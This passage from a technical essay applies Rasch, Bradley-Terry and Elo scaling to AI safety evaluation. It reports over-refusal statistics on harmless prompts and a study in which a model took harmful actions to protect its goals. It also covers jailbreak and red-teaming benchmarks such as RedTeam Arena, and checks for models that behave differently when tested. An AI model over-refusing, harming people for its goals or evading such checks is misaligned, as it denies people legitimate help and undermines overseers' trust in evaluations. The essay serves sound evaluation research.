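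P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's resistance and b is the prompt's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with θ and b in place of two prompts' positions. The method belongs to item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together.

### What a difference in resistance means

Suppose model A has a resistance of 1 and model B has a resistance of 2. Both answer many prompts of difficulty 0 and many of difficulty −3, which are easier to refuse. The formula gives these attack success rates:

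| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Gap | 15 points | 1 point |

The same difference in resistance can produce a gap in failure rates of 15 percentage points or of 1, depending on the prompts. On very hard prompts, with a difficulty of 5, model A would fail 98.2% of the time and model B 95.3%, a gap of about 3 points. At every difficulty, however, model A's odds of failing are e ≈ 2.7 times model B's.

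When every model answers the same prompts, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their ASRs do, so the scale adds only the spacing between models. As in any Bradley-Terry fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and here the wins are refusals. The predicted number is the sum of P(refuse) over all the prompts, which rises with θ, so a model that refused more prompts must have a higher θ. Two models with the same number of refusals get the same θ, whichever prompts they refused.

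The ranking can change when models answer different prompts. If model A received only the prompts at −3 and model B only those at 0, their ASRs would be 1.8% and 11.9%, and model A would look much safer even though it is less resistant. A third model that answered both sets could reveal the mistake. If it failed on 50% of the prompts at 0 and 4.7% of those at −3, its log-odds of failing would differ by 3 between the sets. The fit would then place the sets three units apart and rank model B above model A. This correction assumes that the prompts at −3 are easier to refuse by the same amount for all three models.

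### The verdicts behind the contests

The judge's rating still decides each contest, so the judge's errors affect the scale just as they affect an ASR. Suppose a judge flags every harmful response but also 1% of harmless ones. The judge-error formula then gives models A and B ASRs of 27.6% and 12.8% on the prompts at 0, which implies a distance of 0.96, close to the true distance of 1. On the prompts at −3, their ASRs would be 2.8% and 1.7%, which implies a distance of only 0.53.

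Cruder judges distort distances on the scale more. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted refusals to a large set of mostly harmless prompts in two ways. A search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, a gap of 1.9 in log-odds. When two language-model judges had to agree that a response was a refusal, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%, a gap of 0.7. The counts differ because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational way.

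An evaluator also has to decide which refusals to count. A provider's filter may stop a request before the model answers, the model may refuse, or another filter may remove the model's answer. If the data combine all three, θ describes the whole service rather than the model alone.

A contest between a model and a prompt has only two outcomes, so partial answers don't fit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%, and a provider's filter blocked another 2%. The evaluator has to count the partial and blocked responses as wins for either the model or the prompt, or leave them out.

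The contest also doesn't record how harmful a failure was. To measure this, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded responses on four levels of harmfulness, in addition to counting unsafe ones. Its new training method made failures both rarer and less harmful, but a Rasch scale would only show that they became rarer.

### Prompts that separate models better than others

The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates resistant models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each prompt a discrimination, a:

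P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The higher a is, the more steeply the refusal rate climbs as resistance rises past b. A low a may mean that the request is ambiguous or that the judge is inconsistent about it.

When prompts differ in discrimination, which of two prompts is harder can depend on the model. Suppose prompt X has discrimination a = 0.5 and difficulty b = 0, and prompt Y has a = 2 and b = 0.5. A model with a resistance of 0 refuses X 50% of the time and Y 27% of the time. A model with a resistance of 2 refuses X 73% of the time and Y 95% of the time. So Y is harder for the weaker model, but X is harder for the stronger one. Raising resistance from 0 to 2 also increases the log-odds of refusal by 1 on X and by 4 on Y. Ranking models by resistance can also give a different order from ranking them by ASR, because refusing a prompt with a high a counts for more in the resistance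 estimate.

The evidence mostly suggests that prompts differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted eight benchmarks with both the Rasch model, which assumes every prompt has the same discrimination, and the two-parameter model, which lets discrimination vary. A statistical test rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight, and the estimated discriminations within a benchmark varied about tenfold. The Rasch model still had the better BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, on seven of the eight. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the two-parameter model adds 200 to 1,300 parameters per benchmark and they had only about 170 language models to estimate them from.

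That shortage of models is a practical problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted two halves of the models separately, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Penalizing extreme values raised this to 68%.

In a separate analysis of HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. With a single resistance per language model, the Rasch model predicted the hidden responses better than the more flexible two-parameter model did. An evaluator with a few dozen language models may therefore do better with the Rasch model, or should at least penalise extreme discriminations and check predictions on held-out data.

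### RedTeam Arena

The Rasch model has no place for the attacker, although a skilled attacker can succeed where a beginner fails. A 2024 website, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, added one. In its first game, Bad Words, people tried to persuade language models to say forbidden words. LMSYS treated each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt, and gave all three a score:

P(player wins) = exp(player) / (exp(player) + exp(model + prompt)).

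The log-odds that the player wins are therefore the player's score minus the sum of the model's and prompt's scores. A high prompt score here means the prompt helps the model resist, so the score has the opposite sign from b. If a player with a score of 2 faces a model with a score of 1 and a prompt with a score of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and the player wins 62% of the time.

The additive formula gives each model and each prompt its own score, so 20 models and 500 prompts need only 520 scores. Scoring every combination of model and prompt as a separate opponent would take 10,000, and a game against one model with one prompt wouldn't help to estimate the score for the same model with another prompt. The additive formula needs fewer games because each game helps to estimate both the model's score and the prompt's. Separate scores also distinguish a weak model from an easy prompt, which a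 single score for the combination can't do.

The saving depends on the assumption that scores are additive. If one model is unusually weak on one forbidden word, the formula spreads that weakness over the model's results on all words and the word's results on all models. LMSYS also updated the scores after every game, as in Elo, so the scores can depend on the order of the games.

Saying a rude word does little harm, so the model scores measure how easily people can persuade a model rather than how dangerous it is. LMSYS similarly argued that an easily persuaded model is more controllable, which can be good or bad depending on its use.

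### Difficulty and harmfulness

A prompt can be very harmful (high h) and still easy to refuse (low b), as plain requests about weapons were in Maple and colleagues' results. Across their eleven categories, failure rates on plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a spread of 2.8 units in log-odds. Under jailbreaks built from the same requests, the rates ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%, a spread of 0.5. The jailbreaks removed most of the differences in difficulty between categories, so a difficulty scale based on plain requests would poorly predict failure rates under attack.

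Difficulty alone can't show whether a model was right to answer. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied a set of 315 prompts that its creators had presented as entirely harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them as benign or mostly harmless. One was a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that helps with this loses the contest, and if most models help, the prompt comes out as very hard to refuse. On a harm scale, the same prompt would be near the bottom, and the evaluator would know to remove it.

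An evaluator with both scales can plot each prompt as a point, with one scale on each axis. Each corner of the plot has a different meaning.

| | Models mostly refuse (low b) | Models mostly answer (high b) |
|---|---|---|
| **High h** | Safeguards work | Dangerous requests that get through |
| **Low h** | Harmless requests that models refuse | Ordinary help, or a mislabelled test prompt |

If models refuse according to harm, a prompt's difficulty b should fall as its harmfulness h rises. The two scales have unrelated units and zeros, so subtracting b from h would be meaningless. An evaluator can instead compare how the two scales rank the prompts, or fit a line and find the prompts far from it, which are the ones worth reading.

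Prompts that every model refuses have no finite difficulty, but they should still appear at the edge of the plot, because leaving them out would remove the cases where safeguards work best. Difficulty also depends on which models were tested, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the prompt.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) provides data close to such a plot, but with assigned harm levels instead of a fitted scale. Its 300 requests ranged from level 1, clearly safe, to level 5, clearly harmful. Models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests at level 3 but 57% of the "likely harmful" ones at level 4. Because the levels are only ordinal, this jump could mean that models have a sharp threshold or that levels 3 and 4 are far apart in harm.

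The relationship can also be weak. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model, on requests that were harmful because of the user's intent. Over four steps of increasing severity, the model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them. These coarse figures suggest a small test, but an experiment on the model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. As the researchers copied more of that activity between prompts, the effect on the model's judgments of harm rose to 0.66, while the effect on its refusals levelled off at about 0.25. A model may therefore recognise harm without this having much influence on whether it refuses, which is another reason not to use h as a substitute for b.

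### Refusing harmless requests

The refusals in the lower left corner of the table are over-refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill a stalled computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Over-refusals don't affect scores on a resistance scale based only on harmful prompts, so a model that refuses everything would get the highest score.

Current models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored models on answering the 1,318 requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which look harmful but are benign. Those scores correlated with resistance to the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at between −0.67 and −0.77.

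An average over the three benchmarks therefore mixes two scores that reward refusing with one that rewards answering. The researchers tried to reproduce the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen prompts, and reached a rank correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusing, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to estimate because it measures only strictness, which is not the same as safety. To find out whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, an evaluator has to report its refusals of each separately. The harmless prompts also need to be challenging, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated for the models it examined.

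### One resistance or several

Giving each model a single θ assumes that a model better at refusing one kind of request is also better at refusing the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. They estimated each model's position on each benchmark separately, then analysed the results for the 134 of the study's 192 models that had complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

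They called the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). The third, which they called contextual harm, links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a set of health questions. Its correlation with strictness is 0.65.

This third factor may partly reflect how the responses were judged. AdvBench and the health questions were the only two benchmarks in the study judged by matching phrases in the response, so a model's choice of words could raise or lower both scores together. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries and say they can't clearly decide between two dimensions and three. Their rejection of a single dimension is more secure because a separate analysis of the individual responses also supported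 it.

A single benchmark can have the same problem. Stewart and colleagues analysed the verdicts on 398 HarmBench prompts for 81 models. The prompts fall into three groups: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. When each model had a single resistance, the Rasch model gave the hidden responses a geometric mean probability of 72%. This rose to 77% when each model had a separate resistance for each group.

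The copyright prompts were the main outliers. Resistance to them correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with resistance to the other two groups, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song or a book depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, so a model can pass without recognising anything to refuse. HarmBench is much closer to a single scale without these prompts. When Stewart and colleagues removed them and used the two-parameter model, separating the remaining two groups raised the typical probability only from 75% to 76%, although it helped in all five repetitions.

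Giving each model a single resistance value for all of HarmBench can also create false differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall resistance and found 13 prompts on which the matched models still differed, a pattern psychometricians call differential item functioning. When they instead matched models on their resistance to each group of prompts, only one of these prompts remained, which suggests that most of the 13 arose from mixing different kinds of request. However, the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and the finer matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

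Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single scale fit harmful requests in ten languages. They required the first dimension to be at least 3 times as strong as the second. The ratio was 7.4 in their main dataset but only 3.3 in a second one. Their 61 test-takers were versions of 16 models with different sampling settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 separate models would. The prompts were also more alike, with no copyright requests designed to test memory and no benchmark that rewarded answering. A single scale seems to work reasonably well for a narrow set of harmful requests but badly for "safety" as a whole.

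Even within that set, Zhang and colleagues had to adjust the scale for language. Their statistical model adds terms for how resistant each language model is in each language, how much harder each language makes prompts overall, and how much harder it makes each individual prompt. Of the 61 test-takers, 22 had their highest failure rate in English, although earlier work had led researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data.

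The adjusted scale predicted withheld responses better than simple averages did, except when Zhang and colleagues withheld an entire family of models. They measured how often a safe response received a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one. For responses withheld at random, this happened 94% of the time with the scale and 89% with the best simple method. For a withheld model family, it happened 83% of the time with the scale and 86% with a plain average of how the other models had responded to each prompt in each language. A fitted scale may therefore offer no advantage for predicting how a new developer's model will behave.

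### Shorter tests and odd patterns

Once an evaluator knows how difficult each prompt is, testing a new model may take only a few prompts. An adaptive test starts by assuming the model has an average θ, picks the most informative prompt, records the outcome, updates the estimate and repeats. In the two-parameter model, a prompt's information is a²·P·(1 − P), so the test tends to pick even matches, as adaptive pairing does, and prompts that discriminate well.

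Spagliardi and colleagues tried adaptive testing on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, the adaptive test needed 6 of the 5,694 prompts to reproduce the ranking of new models with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive test. With 17 prompts, the correlation was 0.92 for random selection and 0.90 for the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000.

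Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find that choosing prompts adaptively helped on HarmBench when they estimated models' scores and not just their order. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, estimates from ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. But with 50 prompts, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

This efficiency is more useful for frequent checks during development than for a decision about release. An adaptive test soon stops using prompts that a model is almost certain to refuse, so it has little chance of finding a rare failure on one of them, even though such a failure could matter more than the model's exact rank.

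A fitted scale can also reveal patterns that an ASR does not show. A model that refuses the hard prompts but answers the easy ones may have an ordinary ASR, but its responses are improbable at any level of resistance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for models that behave differently when tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout HarmBench or only in their weakest category of harm. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of the models that had changed in one category but only 35% of those that had changed throughout, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like a more resistant model. Comparing a model's θ with an earlier estimate caught most of these cases, but a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch than one instructed to be cautious.

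### Severity against goals

The experiment in which Jaipersaud and Creager used a severity scale to predict a model's choices also tests whether severity and goal importance simply add up. They wrote 14 goals and 18 harmful actions and combined them into 252 conflicts, in each of which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm. Separate Bradley-Terry fits turned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's comparisons into a scale of goal importance, G, and a scale of harm severity, H. The model then faced each conflict, and the researchers read the log-odds of the harmful choice from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. Their hypothesis was that

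log-odds of harmful choice ≈ α + β_G·G − β_H·H.

This formula has the same additive form as the Rasch model, with the goal and the harm acting in opposite directions. The researchers fitted its three constants to some of the conflicts and tested how well it predicted the rest. It explained 56% of the variance in the withheld conflicts, compared with 23% for goal importance alone and 30% for harm severity alone. It did nearly as well when the researchers withheld every conflict that involved a particular goal or harm. Adding a term that let the effect of a goal depend on the severity of the harm raised the variance explained only from 56% to 59%, which supports simple addition.

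Jaipersaud and Creager also fitted an additive formula that ignored the comparisons and estimated a separate effect for each goal and each harm from the model's choices. It explained 81% of the variance. Here the effect of a harm corresponds to difficulty b, because it measures how readily the model commits the harm, not how severe the model judges it to be. The difference between 56% and 81% is therefore the explained variance lost by using judged importance and severity instead of effects estimated from behaviour.

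Presenting the conflicts differently mostly shifted the whole scale. When the researchers set 94 of them in short fictional scenarios, the log-odds of the harmful choice fell by about 7.5 units, and their spacing changed little on average. The order of the conflicts stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A uniform shift like this is easy to include in an additive model, unlike the effect of Maple and colleagues' jailbreaks, which compressed the differences between categories.

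In the last set-up, a simulated mailbox, the model had to discover the conflict by reading messages. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. But in 84% of runs it neither took the action nor refused it, often because it never got as far as a decision. If an evaluator had counted every run without a harmful action as a win for the model, the fitted estimate of its resistance would have been high, even though it had seldom refused.

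## Testing whether one scale fits the judgments

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every prompt a position even if the judgments don't support a scale, so an evaluator has to check the comparisons themselves. The comparisons must meet stricter conditions to support distances between prompts than to support a ranking.

### What an order and a scale require

Let P(A,B) be the probability that a judge picks prompt A over prompt B as more harmful. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C:

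if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

When this holds for every three prompts, an evaluator can put them in an order that agrees with every majority. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the size of the majorities. Under the same two conditions, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C:

P(A,C) ≥ max(P(A,B), P(B,C)).

The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V imply both forms. In each, P(A,B) = F(h_A − h_B), where F is a rising curve with F(0) = ½. If A is at or above B, and B is at or above C, the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. It is therefore at least as large as either, and since F is rising, A's majority over C is at least as large as the other two majorities.

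Meaningful distances require a further condition, which involves four items:

if P(A,B) ≥ P(C,D), then P(A,C) ≥ P(B,D).

On a scale of differences, the first inequality means that h_A − h_B ≥ h_C − h_D. Adding h_B − h_C to both sides gives h_A − h_C ≥ h_B − h_D, which is the second inequality. The derivation works for any rising curve F, so an evaluator can check the condition without choosing between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone.

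Judgments can satisfy strong transitivity and still fail this condition. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats D 60%. On a single scale, the gaps between A and C and between B and D both include the gap between B and C. The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, so A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. If A beats C 75% of the time and B beats D 85%, no set of positions on one scale fits these rates, even though the order is clearly A, B, C, D.

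### A hidden cycle and a false distance

Suppose prompt A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Every prompt wins half of its comparisons. Since a Bradley-Terry fit matches each prompt's total wins, it puts all three at the same position and predicts 50% for every pair. Three prompts that nobody could tell apart would produce the same scale.

The pattern is visible only in the individual pairs, and only with enough data. By a standard chi-squared test, if the three prompts were equal, a misfit this large would occur in about 1 in 2,000 studies with 100 comparisons per pair, and in 12% of studies with 20 comparisons per pair.

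The three-way tie also depends on which other prompts are in the set. If the evaluator adds a reworded copy of B, A gains another opponent it usually beats, and C gains another it usually loses to. The average win rates become 53% for A, 50% for B and 47% for C, so the fit ranks A first and C last, although no judgment has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how near-copies of a player distort Elo ratings in the same way. An evaluator who includes reworded duplicates to check a judge's consistency should leave the extra copies out of the fit.

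One scale can also fail to fit judgments that give a consistent order, because the distances they imply are inconsistent. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 70% of the time. The majority result for each pair fits the order A, B, C. But the first two results each give odds of 9 to 1, which multiply to 81 to 1, so Bradley-Terry predicts from them that A beats C 98.8% of the time. When fitted to all three pairs, with equal numbers of comparisons, the model predicts 73%, 73% and 87%, which is wrong by about 17 points on every pair.

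Unequal noise can't explain these figures. Even in Thurstone's general formula, the combined noise for A and C is at most the sum of the combined noises for the other two pairs, so A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue that failures of this general kind are common in games, and prove that Elo scores misrepresent even some simple games with a clear order.

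### Why harm judgments may cycle

Harm has several components, and a judge can weigh them differently in each pair. The table ranks three invented requests on three of them.

| Request | Severity for each victim | Likelihood of success | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poison a family's meal | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
| B: track an ex-partner's movements | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
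| C: send a scam email to thousands of people | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

Suppose a judge picks whichever request is worse on two of the three components. A is worse than B on severity and victims, B is worse than C on severity and likelihood, and C is worse than A on likelihood and victims. The judge makes no random errors, so repeating the comparisons would produce the same cycle every time.

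A panel's majority verdicts can form a cycle even if each judge is consistent. If a third of the judges care only about severity, a third only about likelihood and a third only about the number of victims, the panel can rate A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, each by a majority of two to one. An evaluator should therefore look for cycles within each judge's verdicts before pooling them.

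Responses add a fourth component, usable detail. A complete guide to a minor crime may lose to a vague hint about a major one in one comparison and beat a similar hint in the next. Ma and colleagues asked their judge to pick the response with "more actionable dangerous information" and listed specificity, completeness and real-world harm as considerations without giving them weights, so the judge could weigh them differently from one comparison to the next. A judge who gave each item one total, for example by multiplying severity, likelihood and number of victims, could never produce a cycle. Asking about a single component makes cycles less likely for the same reason.

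The most direct evidence on harm is encouraging but narrow. Jaipersaud and Creager's severity scale covers 22 actions, compared in all 231 possible pairs. When they withheld some of the pairs, the scale correctly predicted which action was judged more severe in 96.0% of the withheld pairs. The ranking hardly changed when they left out any one of five wordings of the question. But all the judgments came from one model, and the actions differ so widely in severity that many pairs are easy to judge. Predicting which action is judged more severe also doesn't show that the scale correctly measures how much more severe it is.

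They also looked for "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything else, such as a human life they wouldn't trade for money. If the model treated deception or coercion this way, it would avoid those actions more than their severity implied. Adding a separate adjustment for each type of harm improved predictions of the model's choices only slightly, so a single severity scale predicted them almost as well.

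### Cycles in language-model judges

Chance and position bias also produce cycles. If a judge tosses a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight equally likely sets of verdicts are cycles, so 25% of triples will be cycles on average. A judge that always picks the first item shown produces a cycle whenever the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. Averaging over both orders and repeating the comparisons should remove these kinds of cycles, but not those that come from shifting criteria.

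In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models clearly differed in ability, and 8.5% did when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of which models it compared, not far below the rate coin tosses would produce.

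Position bias explained much of this. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where order changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to shifts in the judge's criteria, though their experiment doesn't show which criteria shifted.

Averaging over many instructions removed most of the cycles. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three whose overall win rates formed a cycle. However, the win rates still departed slightly from a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

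Small discrepancies like this matter when an evaluator compares every model with one fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then ran a round robin, comparing every model with every other, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With both methods corrected for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. A version that needs fewer comparisons, because it matches each model mainly with others of similar strength, did almost as well. A round robin doesn't remove cycles, but it keeps the ranking from depending on a single baseline.

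How the evaluator extracts a verdict also affects the number of cycles. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, counted intransitive triples among answers to MT-Bench questions. When each judge named the better answer in both orders, the rate was 2.2% for GPT-4o and 21.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the probabilities behind the verdicts before picking a winner lowered the rates to 0.3% and 2.3%. Both this study and that of Xu and colleagues found more cycles when the judge was asked to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

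Ratings that give each answer a single number can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. The absence of cycles is therefore no evidence that the ratings measure one quality. A judge who rates one response for its detail and the next for its severity will still produce a ranking, and the inconsistency will be harder to find than in paired comparisons.

Published rates of intransitivity often aren't comparable. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to any group containing a cycle, not the share of triples that cycle. It also treats a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as non-transitive, although three closely spaced answers on a single scale could easily produce that result. Wang and colleagues also count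 such triples as non-transitive, so part of the improvement from averaging probabilities may come from having fewer ties.

All three studies concern the quality of answers to ordinary requests, not harm. Their judges are older models, and stronger judges gave fewer cyclic judgments, so current ones may do better. But judges may shift their criteria more when asked a general question about harm than when asked which answer is better.

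### Four checks

The cheapest check is to count cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith. If a judge has compared every pair of n prompts once, and prompt i won s_i times, the number of cyclic triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of triples. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one prompt beats both others, and the second term is the number of these triples. If five prompts have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2 cyclic triples. Coin tosses would give 2.5 on average, so these judgments are hardly more consistent than chance. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of cycles. For five prompts, T_max is 5, so the coefficient is 0.6, only slightly above the coin-toss average of 0.5.

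When a judge has compared only some of the pairs, the evaluator can count cycles among the triples in which the judge compared all three pairs. 200 prompts and 2,000 random pairs would give about 1,300 such triples.

Having fewer cycles than coin tosses would produce is only weak evidence that one scale fits the judgments. A fairer baseline is the number of cycles in verdicts simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, which predicts some cycles among close prompts. Even this comparison can miss a real cycle. With one verdict per pair, the 60% cycle described above produces a cyclic triple 28% of the time, compared with 25% for three equal prompts. The 90–90–70 pattern is easier to detect because it produces a cyclic triple 25% of the time, compared with the 13% that its Bradley-Terry fit predicts.

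A model whose choices contain few cycles may still rank the items differently when the comparisons are repeated. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. A Llama model was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets. But a Qwen model, the least consistent on three of them, produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Neither measure can detect a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer prompt.

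The next check is to withhold some pairs, fit the scale to the rest and predict the withheld results. The evaluator should withhold every verdict on a pair so that the fit uses none of them. The evaluator should also score the predicted percentages, not just the predicted winner. If A–C is the withheld pair in the 90–90–70 example, the fit predicts the right winner, but its 98.8% is far from the actual 70%. Widely separated pairs are especially useful to withhold because errors in the distances add up along the scale.

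However, good predictions don't prove that the Bradley-Terry model is right. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Elo often predicted results well even though the games did not fit that model.

An evaluator should then look at the pairs and prompts that fit worst. In the 90–90–70 example, with 100 comparisons per pair, A's result against C is more than five standard errors below the prediction. A prompt's errors should be squared before they are added, because otherwise they cancel out whenever its predicted and actual wins match. Reading the worst-fitting prompts may reveal an ambiguous request, or show that most errors involve comparisons between two types of harm. But among 2,000 pairs, about 100 will miss by more than two standard errors by chance alone. Deleting poorly fitting pairs and prompts would improve the fit, but it might also remove the best evidence against a single scale.

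Finally, an evaluator can apply a formal test. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any set of positions could have produced the results, given a chosen curve F:

1. Split the verdicts on each pair into two halves, and fit the positions to the first half.
2. For each pair, let k be the number of verdicts in the second half, Z the number that item i won, and q the fitted probability that i wins. Calculate Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + q² − 2qZ/k. On average, this equals the squared gap between the true probability and q.
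3. Add up the results over all pairs.
4. Simulate many datasets from scales that fit perfectly, and reject the model if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Makur and Singh applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the most frequently compared models and repeating the random split many times. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small sets of models, rising to about 60% for 21 models. Both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone failed on the larger set, so changing the curve would not have helped. They suggest that a single scale is accurate for groups of about nine models.

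The test can't use pairs with only one verdict or check the fit for pairs that nobody compared. It also assumes that verdicts are independent, but repeated answers from one language model may not be. Its result depends on the amount of data, so it can miss a large misfit in a small study and reject the scale because of a trivial one in a huge study.

### When the scale doesn't fit

A failed test may not matter if the evaluator needs only a ranking. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets, including one with almost 1.5 million votes on 129 language models. But they also proved that if opponents are chosen uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit with enough data ranks items by their average win rate, which is the true order under strong transitivity. A mild misfit can therefore distort the distances between scores without changing the ranking.

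The guarantee fails if only weak transitivity holds. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 74%, so the fit ranks B first even though A beats each opponent more often than not. The ranking can also be wrong under strong transitivity if the pairing is uneven, which is another drawback of adaptive pairing.

If the misfit is too large to ignore, the evaluator can fit a separate scale for each type of harm. This is reasonable when most of the errors involve comparisons between types, and the three factors behind scores on safety benchmarks suggest that it will sometimes be necessary. However, the evaluator can't then use the scales to tell whether a given fraud request is worse than a given weapons request. Separate scales for severity, likelihood and number of victims would still allow such comparisons, but someone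 would have to decide how much weight to give each.

A model with more dimensions can represent cycles directly. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes one that extends each player's Elo score with terms for cyclic results. Such models need many comparisons. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, a multidimensional model gave the best predictions on only one of the eight datasets, a card game with about 4,600 matches for each type of deck. A multidimensional model also doesn't place every prompt on a single scale from less to more harmful.

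With a partial order, the evaluator ranks one prompt above another only where the evidence is clear, and leaves prompts that form a cycle unranked among themselves. The method Yu and colleagues use to detect cycles puts such prompts into groups and gives the groups a strict order. A few mistaken verdicts can merge many prompts into one group, so it is safer to use only pairs where a convincing majority of verdicts agree. In many games, cycles are common among middling players and rare among the best and worst. If harm judgments follow the same pattern, a partial order would still identify the most dangerous prompts.

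Yu and colleagues used the groups to clean training data. They reordered the answers in each group by number of wins, discarded the verdicts that conflicted with the new order, and trained judges on the remaining 80% or so. This cut their measure of non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. An evaluator shouldn't discard conflicting verdicts before testing whether one scale fits, because the remaining data would fit well even if no such scale exists.

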